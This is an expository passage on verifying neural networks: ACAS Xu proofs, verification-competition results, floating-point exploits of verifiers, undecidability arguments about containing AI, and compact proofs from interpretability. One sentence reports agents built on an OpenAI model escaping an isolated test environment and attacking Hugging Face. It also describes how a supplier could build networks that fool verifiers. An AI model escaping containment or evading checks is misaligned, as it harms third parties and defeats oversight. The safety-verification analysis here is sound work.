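Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. ACAS Xu uses sensor data about the aircraft and a nearby intruder to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3 degrees a second.

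The developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. It gives every advisory a score, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

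Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues pointed out that such tests cannot rule out bad advice, because a network's inputs vary continuously, so they wrote ten properties to prove. Two forbid the advisory "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, under slightly different conditions. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks they covered. Another property keeps the score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved four properties of single networks, including one that requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. One of these four proofs took about 50 hours.

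The proof for the 41 networks also shows that verification can take far less work than the worst case. Reluplex's deepest nesting of splits averaged 47 levels. A complete tree of that depth would have about 140 trillion cases, but Reluplex needed only about 37,000 splits per network. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on roughly a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to decide all the others.

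One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, but Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The counterexamples were correct and revealed a mistake in the specification. The researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

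All ten properties concern one answer from one network, but a collision depends on a sequence of answers and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. Engineers call this closed-loop analysis, because each advisory changes the position from which the system chooses the next one. Bak and Tran used backreachability, which works backwards from unsafe positions to the positions that could lead to them, and rounded positions to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. They found encounters that the networks handle unsafely.

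Bak and Tran trace one encounter second by second. In part of it, the distance to the intruder falls by more than half in 11 seconds. The networks advise a weak right turn for most of that time and then a strong one. At least four of the 45 networks produce these advisories, because the previous advisory and the remaining time determine which network runs next. The relative heading changes by exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees each second, which means the aircraft is following every advisory immediately and the intruder is flying straight, so late or incorrect steering cannot explain the danger.

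These findings are compatible with the 2017 proofs. In those 11 seconds, no network advises "clear of conflict", so none breaks a rule against giving that advice to an aircraft with an intruder ahead. The rules don't require the turns the networks advise to be early or sharp enough to avoid a collision. A proof that a driver always brakes when there is a car ahead doesn't show that the driver brakes in time. To analyze collisions, Bak and Tran needed a mathematical description of how aircraft move, so their conclusion depends on that description as well as on the networks' weights.

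### The verification competition

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. The ten ACAS Xu properties give 186 questions when the first four are applied to all 45 networks. Ladner and colleagues allowed each verifier 116 seconds per question. Three verifiers each answered all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

ACAS Xu is one of the test sets in VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition held every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores nothing. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

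*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted verifiers in 2025 and one later withdrew. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, won both years. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second in 2026.

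In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Of these answers, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples, so it proved the property in about 59% of all the questions. The 94% depends heavily on which questions the organisers included. Nearly a third came from a single test set with very small networks, and the results on the different sets vary a great deal:

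| Test set | What the networks do | Weights | Questions settled by the best verifier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 (418 proofs, 662 counterexamples) |
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 (139 proofs, 47 counterexamples) |
| ml4acopf | predict power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 (62 proofs, 6 counterexamples) |
| Traffic signs | recognise road signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45 (0 proofs, 36 counterexamples) |
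| CIFAR-100 | sort images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 (127 proofs, 33 counterexamples) |
| TinyImageNet | sort images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 (139 proofs, 39 counterexamples) |
| VGGNet16 | classify photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 (18 proofs, 0 counterexamples) |

Many of the test sets concern local robustness. Others concern how badly the predicted settings for a power grid could violate physical limits, whether a larger input produces a larger output, or whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable.

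The difficulty of a question depends on how many units remain undecided over the whole region, so a small network with a large region can be harder to verify than a huge network with a tiny one. This makes the number of weights a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it. Some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change, which fixes the state of most units.

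Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the images were both correctly classified and locally robust at ε = 2/255. For a second network, with ε = 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Widening the first network raised its accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the proved share to 60.3%, partly because more questions were unresolved after 1,000 seconds. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 questions were unresolved after that time.

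The sentence classifiers in safeNLP come closest to the uses people have in mind for language models. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies. The designers reworded each sentence several ways without changing its meaning, then found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. A proof shows that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any rewording whose list falls outside the box. Even for this narrow property, there were 662 counterexamples and 418 proofs, though some of the counterexamples may be points that no actual sentence produces.

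### Transformers and wrong answers from verifiers

Most language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. A transformer's attention layers multiply computed values by one another and apply exponential functions, so knowing which units are active does not make the network linear, as it would in a ReLU network. The two image transformers in VNN-COMP have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. To make verification feasible, their designers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one standard component with another. Both networks classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

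α,β-CROWN produced proofs for 123 of 200 robustness questions about these transformers. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result is hard to interpret because the designers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample. A verifier that always returned "proved" would probably get a perfect score. Ladner and colleagues warn that this test set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

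Two other sets test verifiers more directly. The designer of the logic puzzles knew in advance which ones had solutions. The designers of SoundnessBench hid counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. On the 60 SoundnessBench questions, the organisers recorded one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and eight from another leading verifier. A verifier is part of the trusted base of every proof it reports, like the compilers and proof checkers described earlier. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require verifiers to output their proofs, so that a separate and much simpler program could check them.

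*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also describes an attempt to get guarantees for larger language models, BERT-tiny (4.4 million weights) and GPT-2 (124 million). For GPT-2, the researchers tried to certify that small changes to the numbers representing the text would not change the model's choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their method calculates limits on the output from how steeply it changes with the input, and adds a safety factor to allow for error. With a factor of 1.5, random samples and deliberate attacks showed that some of the claims were false. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no false claims in 450 checks on the two models. The larger factor reduced the share of claims they could certify from 54% to 40% at one of the three sizes of change they tried.

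The safety factor of 2 therefore came from observation, so the certificates are not proofs. GPT-2 is also small compared with current large language models. The competition's results provide no evidence that premise 3 holds for models of their size, even for local robustness.

### When rounding makes a proof false

Most verifiers model a network as if it used exact real numbers, but computers run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. If a network adds 16,777,216 to an input of 1 and then subtracts 16,777,216, the answer should be 1, but the computer rounds the intermediate sum to 16,777,216 and returns 0. If it did the subtraction before adding the 1, it would return 1. So two computers that perform the same additions in a different order can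 produce different outputs from the same network.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can change a network's classification when two classes have nearly equal scores. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit this systematically. For an already trained network, they found inputs that refuted robustness claims from a complete verifier, one that in principle always returns yes or no. They also designed networks for which an incomplete verifier, one that may return "unknown", gave wrong results. A dishonest supplier who knew which verifier an auditor planned to use could therefore design a network to pass.

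Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model rounding either accurately or conservatively, both in its own calculations and in the network's. A conservative verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and at each unit it allows for the largest error that the network's rounding could add. If the correct class still scores highest after these allowances, the proof also holds for the network as it runs with rounding. The allowances loosen the bounds, so the verifier will return "unknown" more often.

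Exact arithmetic would remove rounding from the verifier's own calculations, but Katz and colleagues found it at least ten times slower, and Reluplex used floating-point numbers instead. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues said that this increased their confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness, so their ACAS Xu proofs lack that guarantee. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on ordinary processors, but many verifiers now rely on graphics processors for speed.

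Rounding also complicated the competition's rules. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the input or output limits by up to a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample slightly outside the permitted region. Since 2026, the input has had to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still earns its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof.

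Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a compromise. A borderline counterexample might be valid with one version of the software and invalid with another, and the rule makes the result reproducible without determining which version is right. A proof about a deployed network therefore has to specify the software and hardware that will run it, including the order in which they add numbers. If the operator later moves the weights to a different processor, the proof may no longer apply.

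## What cannot be derived without running the system

The verifiers in the last section often failed to meet premise 3 because they ran out of time, which better methods might fix. Some writers go further and argue that it is mathematically impossible to work out in advance what an advanced AI system will do. They may mean that no general method exists, that a method exists but takes too much computation to be practical, or that no method takes less computation than running the system.

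Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, but people often treat them as the same claim. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), for example, starts from theorems about what no general method can decide and concludes that the behavior of sufficiently powerful AI models will be irreducible and unpredictable.

### Rice's theorem

No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose a program named HALTS could do this. It could then be used to write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program P and runs HALTS to check whether P would halt if given its own text as input. CONTRARY then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and halting if it is no. When CONTRARY is given its own text, it therefore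 loops forever if HALTS's answer is that it will halt, and halts if the answer is that it won't. So HALTS is wrong about at least one program, whatever method it uses. Computer scientists call the halting problem undecidable, which means that no single method finishes with the right answer in every case.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs compute. His theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length.

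The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether a program returns the square of its input. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, they would write a new program that takes a number n, runs T on I, throws away the result and then returns n². If T halts, the new program squares numbers. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches its last step and returns nothing. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts. The same trick works for any other property that the theorem covers. (If programs that never return anything have the property, one uses the opposite property instead.)

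### From all programs to one AI system

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a checker that takes a program and its data and returns "true" if running the program would harm people. They then describe a program that runs another program, T, on an input, I, in isolation and then carries out a harmful operation. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a checker that was always right would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

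The theorem concerns programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, by assuming that such a machine could simulate every possible program. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly claims that no verifier can certify that an AI system able to run any program will behave safely on all inputs.

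Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. For one program and one yes-or-no question, there is always a program that gives the right answer, either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no". People may not know which, but the theorem doesn't show that they can't find out.

Even if no procedure can verify every program, it may still be possible to verify a particular one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Steve Omohundro, who together with Max Tegmark has called for AI systems with proofs of safety, argues that nobody needs to verify software in general, because people can design their own systems to be verifiable.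 This applies better to handwritten software than to trained networks, whose weights nobody chose with a proof in mind, although developers can train networks to be easier to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply. They wrote that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER answered that people could build even a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That restriction would give up a significant capability, since language models now routinely write and run programs.

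A system that can run arbitrary programs can still have provable properties. For example, a controller could let an AI system write any program, run that program for at most a million steps, and pass on the result if it is a number between 0 and 1, or output 0 otherwise. The controller's output always lies between 0 and 1, and proving this requires no knowledge of the inner program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2025) describes a general version, in which a "judge" function checks each output and replaces any that it rejects with one that it accepts. The hard part is writing a judge that recognises harm to people, which is a problem for premise 4 and has little to do with undecidability.

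### Safety as a statement about every run

Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* why failing to find a danger is much less conclusive than finding one. A Σ₁ statement has the form "there is a w that passes the check", and a Π₁ statement has the form "every w passes the check", where a program can carry out each check in a finite time. "This program has a security flaw" is Σ₁, since one successful attack establishes it. "This program has no security flaw" is Π₁, and failed attacks don't establish it unless they are known to cover every possible attack.

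For example, in July 2026, agents built on an OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

Kang and Kim prove that an AI searcher's failure to find a flaw in a program cannot, in general, establish that the program is safe, even if the searcher was trained on every known attack. Suppose the searcher has a computable rule for when to give up. If it wrongly reported "no violation found" for only finitely many unsafe programs, someone could list those programs in a table and correct the reports. The searcher and the table together would then decide which programs are unsafe, but Kang and Kim show, by the same argument from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide this. Any such searcher must therefore miss infinitely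 many unsafe programs.

They also say that undecidability does not rule out a safety proof for a particular program. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. Hoare's equation similarly stays true after every repetition of the division loop. A finite proof can therefore cover infinitely many runs.

### Millions of machines without a general method

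Research on the busy beaver problem shows how far people can get case by case. The problem concerns Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a small table of rules. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n internal states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. A program that could compute S(n) for every n could decide whether any such machine halts from a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped. No program can decide this for every machine, so no program can compute S(n) for every n.

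Alfonseca and colleagues used the Busy Beaver puzzle to illustrate how hard containment would be, and mentioned about 40 five-state machines that nobody had yet proved to run forever. One specialist predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is 47,176,870.

A machine-checked proof settles whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines halts. No universal method was available, so the proof uses many limited ones, each able to handle a large family of machines. Most of these methods look for a kind of invariant, which is a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, that no step of the machine leads out of, and in which the machine never halts. None of the methods worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000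 lines long. Another of the thirteen enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which would take about 10³⁵ years to run at a billion steps a second.

The case-by-case approach also has limits. Whether some six-state machines halt appears to depend on hard, unsolved problems in mathematics. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this from ZF. In that case, a program that ran this machine and did something harmful only after it halted would be safe, but nobody could prove that from ZF.

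So there are particular programs whose behavior cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. CSER argues that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and the 748-state machine did. But nobody designed the six-state machines to be difficult, and nobody designs the weights of a neural network. There is no evidence that questions about real networks depend on unsolved mathematics of this sort, but questions about very small programs can, and real networks are far larger.

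### A finite number of inputs

Rice's theorem concerns programs with no limit on their memory or running time. A single pass through a language model has both limits. Suppose that the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads exactly 1,000 at a time. The number of possible inputs is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699.

For each input, the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic and returns a probability for every possible next token. In principle, one could check the model's output for every input against a specification. This check always finishes with the right answer, so any property that a program can check output by output is decidable for this model. Melo and colleagues make the same argument for a network with L-bit inputs, of which there are 2^L, and call the problem decidable but intractable.

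No realistic amount of computing could check every possible input. If a billion computers had each checked a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵ by now.

However, a large number of inputs doesn't by itself make a proof difficult. In its last step, a language model turns scores into probabilities by replacing each score with a positive number and dividing each by the total. The probabilities therefore add up to 1, apart from rounding, on all 10^4,699 inputs, and the proof takes one line. Nobody has such a short proof that the model never gives dangerous advice, even if "dangerous" could be defined. Properties such as local robustness fall between these extremes. Checking local robustness is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

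A model usually generates more than one token, adding each to its input before producing the next. If it always outputs the most probable token and its input is limited to the latest 1,000, those 1,000 tokens determine everything that follows. Whether it stops is still decidable in principle, because after at most about 10^4,699 tokens it must have either stopped or repeated an earlier 1,000-token input, which means its output will loop forever.

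If a model can store notes in a file that may grow without limit, the system could carry out any computation, so no general method can decide whether such systems halt. In an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues point out that an agent may never halt even if its model always does, because another program can keep calling the model in a loop. They propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, which restores decidability.

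Every real computer has limited memory, and a machine with n bits has at most 2^n states. Kang and Kim accept that undecidability therefore doesn't strictly apply to real computers. But for a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, 2^n has about 40 billion digits, so there are far too many states to check one by one. In practice, a safety proof needs an invariant or some other way to avoid listing the states, just as it would for a machine with unlimited memory. Internet access adds a different problem, because the model's inputs then depend on people and machines that the description of the model leaves out.

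### Computational irreducibility

Even for one program and one input, the quickest way to get the result may be to carry out every step. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram calls such behaviour computationally irreducible and illustrates it with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule.

Suppose each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and at each step a cell becomes 1 if at least one of its two neighbours was 1, and 0 otherwise. From a single 1, this rule produces a chessboard pattern. After t steps, the cell at distance d from the original 1 contains 1 exactly when d is at most t and d + t is even. We can therefore work out that the cell at distance 7 contains 0 after a million steps, because 1,000,007 is odd, without computing the steps in between.

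Another rule, which Wolfram numbers 30, is hardly more complicated. It first asks whether the cell or its right neighbour was 1. If so, the cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's old value, and if not, it copies that value. From a single 1, the first four rows are

```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

The pattern soon becomes so irregular that Wolfram uses it as an example of a pattern whose individual cells are difficult to compute directly. Filling in every row up to step 1,000,000 takes about a trillion updates.

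A shortcut counts only if it saves a substantial amount of work. Wolfram notes that one can always construct a formula for the outcome, but that it helps only if it is easy to evaluate. Tables can also save work. In rule 30, a cell's value after two steps depends on only five cells, so a table with 32 entries can replace two steps with one. In his note *More complicated rules*, he explains that tables for larger blocks and more steps are worthwhile only if some large blocks occur often enough.

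Wolfram expects almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple to be irreducible. He derives this from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a broad, unproven hypothesis about nature and computation. If the principle is right, many systems satisfy premises 1 and 2 completely but fail premise 3.

### Weak emergence and the status of a simulation

The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define emergence. As *Strengthening Weak Emergence* summarises his account, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if nobody can derive it from the system's starting state and rules except by simulation. (AI researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that appear unexpectedly in training, which is a separate matter.)

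Bedau took many of his examples from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The R-pentomino, an arrangement of five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable, repeating and steadily moving pieces. People learned this by running it. By contrast, anybody can prove that a two-by-two square of live cells on an empty grid never changes. Each live cell has three live neighbours, so it survives, and no dead cell has more than two, so none comes alive.

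A simulation like that of the R-pentomino could count as analysis or as observation. The rules and the five starting cells fix the pattern at step 1,103, and a person could work it out by hand. This makes the simulation a long calculation, or an inference in Beisbart and Norton's terms. Weakly emergent behaviour can then still be derived from a full description of the system.

Somebody who runs a simulation learns the result much as an experimenter does, by setting up a starting state, waiting and looking. The result usually gives little idea of what would have happened if the starting state had been slightly different. A person who "derives" a language model's answer by doing all its multiplications has run the model, so for AI systems it makes more sense to count simulation as observation. Running the model on an isolated computer can still replace a riskier kind of observation, because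 people can see the answer before anybody acts on it.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* also describes a dispute over whether "except by simulation" states a fact about the system or only about the people who study it. Bedau meant it as a fact about the system. Critics such as Wilson reply that limits on what people can derive are limits on what they can know. If the critics are right, better mathematics might make some weakly emergent behaviour predictable.

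### Time-sharing computers

Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) gives the example of time-sharing computers, which serve many users at once by switching rapidly between their programs. The engineers who first designed them had only fragments of theory, and most of their predictions about performance were badly wrong. They made progress by building the systems, watching how they behaved with real users and improving them in stages. Simon allowed that a theory might have made these experiments unnecessary, but none had, and he knew of nobody with a specific idea of how one could have.

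Simon argued only that the engineers lacked a shortcut, which is a weaker claim than irreducibility, the claim that no shortcut exists. Even a complete description of the computer would not have been enough to predict its performance, because that also depended on what users asked it to do. People who work with language models face both difficulties, which are better reasons to run the models than Rice's theorem is.

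### What irreducibility leaves predictable

People seldom prove that a particular system is irreducible, because they would have to show that every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, takes about as much work as running the system. Theorists can prove something close to this for specially constructed programs, but they have few tools for other programs. Wolfram himself says only that the behaviour in one of his illustrations "appears to be" irreducible. Engineers can often train a small neural network to imitate a larger one fairly closely, which suggests that much of the larger network's work was avoidable.

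*Setting the Demons Loose* argues that computational irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability. Rule 30 illustrates this. At each step, its pattern can spread by only one cell in each direction, so after a million steps every cell more than a million places from the start still contains 0. Wolfram calls this regularity superficial, but many safety requirements are superficial in the same way. They require only that a system stay within certain limits, which can sometimes be shown without predicting its exact behavior.

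Even coarse predictions may depend on observation. In the Game of Life, simple models that work with averages predict some large-scale properties well when fitted to simulation data, but models built from the rules for single cells have predicted them badly. One coarse property of a neural network is its average output over random inputs. Some researchers conjecture that deducing such averages from the weights need not take more computation than estimating them by sampling.

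## Estimating behaviour from the weights instead of from samples

A proof of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of a single input. People who use a network usually want to know something broader, such as how often it answers correctly across all the inputs it might get. They normally estimate this by sampling, or running the network on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. Some researchers are trying to work out these averages from the weights instead, either with proofs or, less ambitiously, with estimates that need no more computation than sampling.

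### Proofs that rest on an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a very small transformer, with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained it 151 times from different random starting weights, and the resulting networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs on average.

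There are only 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so anyone can prove how accurate one of these networks is by running it on all of them. This brute-force proof is observation with complete coverage, like running SUM on every input. It is exact, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number to the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues used four numbers in their main experiments because that was the longest list for which the brute-force proof was feasible. They also tested their approach on 604 other networks, with lists of various lengths.

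To find shorter proofs, they used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights what procedure it carries out. An attention layer assigns each number in the input a share of attention, then passes on an average of what the numbers contribute, weighted by those shares. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in the input 10, 50, 30, 20, the 50 gets tens of billions of times as much attention as the 30. The layer then copies whatever gets the attention, so the largest number nearly always gets the highest score.

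The layer outputs a weighted average, so several smaller numbers together cannot push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. To cover the input 10, 50, 30, 20, it is therefore enough to check the inputs made up of 50, the final 20 and at most one of 10 and 30. The last number needs separate treatment because the network computes its answer at that position. There are fewer than 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose the largest number, the last number and one other. The resulting proof takes about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The guarantee is below the true accuracy because the proof counts every input it cannot settle as a mistake.

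Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, and 100 of them are shorter still, because they check combinations of only two numbers at a time. Some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
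| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, with a cruder bound on one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick keeps information that a short proof would otherwise lose. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd. Another part contributes 0 when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, plus or minus 1 depending on a different number. The total is never below 9. A proof that finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 and −1, for a bound of −1, because it lets the largest number be odd in one part and even in the other. Bounding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately went wrong in the same way. If the proof first moves the second part's average, 0 or 10, into the first part, the minima become 10 and −1, and the bound is 9.

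The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely. So a shorter proof needs a better explanation.

### Why the errors add up

No explanation fits a trained network exactly, and what is left over looks like noise. A proof has to cover the worst case for this noise. Suppose 100 errors, each of size 0.01, have unrelated signs. Most of them cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.1. But a proof that doesn't show why they cancel has to allow for a sum of 1.

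Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and they ran into it even in their tiny transformer. The model computes attention scores by multiplying four tables of weights together. Simplifying each table separately introduces only small errors, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the tables in full, but a short proof is supposed to save that work. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer.

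Later researchers have used compact proofs mostly to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concerns networks that learned to combine the elements of a finite group, such as the possible rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier explanations of how these networks work conflicted. The paper offers another and shows that it leads to shorter proofs, which guarantee higher accuracy for the networks than proofs based on the earlier explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents compact proofs as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

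These proofs also need a person to explain each network first. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes to automate that step with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity across many layers as a combination of features. The proof compares this description with the real network one layer at a time. If a layer can multiply a difference by at most K, the error bound after that layer is K times the previous bound, plus any new error from the description. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the bounds after four layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0.

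The researchers worked mainly with a language model that has 33 million weights and writes simple stories. They got meaningful bounds for some single layers, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything. Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same unit at once. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total on an average unit. Changing the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% but also increased its reconstruction error by 20%. The researchers still describe the method as impractical for large models.

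### Estimates without proof

Gross and colleagues suggested that it might help to ask what errors typically do instead of the worst they could do. If there is no known reason for 100 errors to have the same sign, one can assume that they mostly cancel, and revise the assumption if somebody finds a reason. The result is a mechanistic estimate, which is deduced from the network's weights but can still be wrong. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a research programme based on such estimates. ARC also funded the work on compact proofs.

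ARC contrasts mechanistic estimates, which are deduced from a network's structure, with the inductive reasoning behind sampling. For example, a network might take strings of 20 bits as input and always output 0 or 1. An analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network then returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would put the average close to 1, because randomly chosen inputs are probably typical. The mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the analysis gives no reason to connect those 100 inputs with the other million. If the network does return 1 every time, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, which would raise the estimate to 1. Without that explanation the estimate is absurd, so the approach depends on finding good explanations.

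A mechanistic method may still run the network. In another of ARC's examples, a network takes 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, which is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter, but it cannot account for the 49%, which is a coincidence, so the estimator has to compute all 1,024 outputs. As noted earlier, a run of a deterministic program is a derivation about one input. ARC objects only to treating the inputs somebody has tried as evidence about the rest.

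Knowing a network's structure can save an enormous amount of work when failures are rare. Suppose that a detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating each condition separately takes roughly a million samples, so about three million are enough. Sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸.

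The saving depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose instead that when the first holds, the second holds one time in a thousand, and when both hold, the third holds one time in a thousand. The probability of a catastrophe would then be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate, and the three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the dependence. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the analysis.

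### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network architecture has an estimation method that does at least as well as sampling, provided the method is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and a person need not be able to understand it.

Let A be the network's true average output, V the variance of its outputs across inputs, and G the estimate. For any tolerance ε, the method has to meet three requirements:

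1. It takes at most a constant times 1/ε² as long as a single run of the network.
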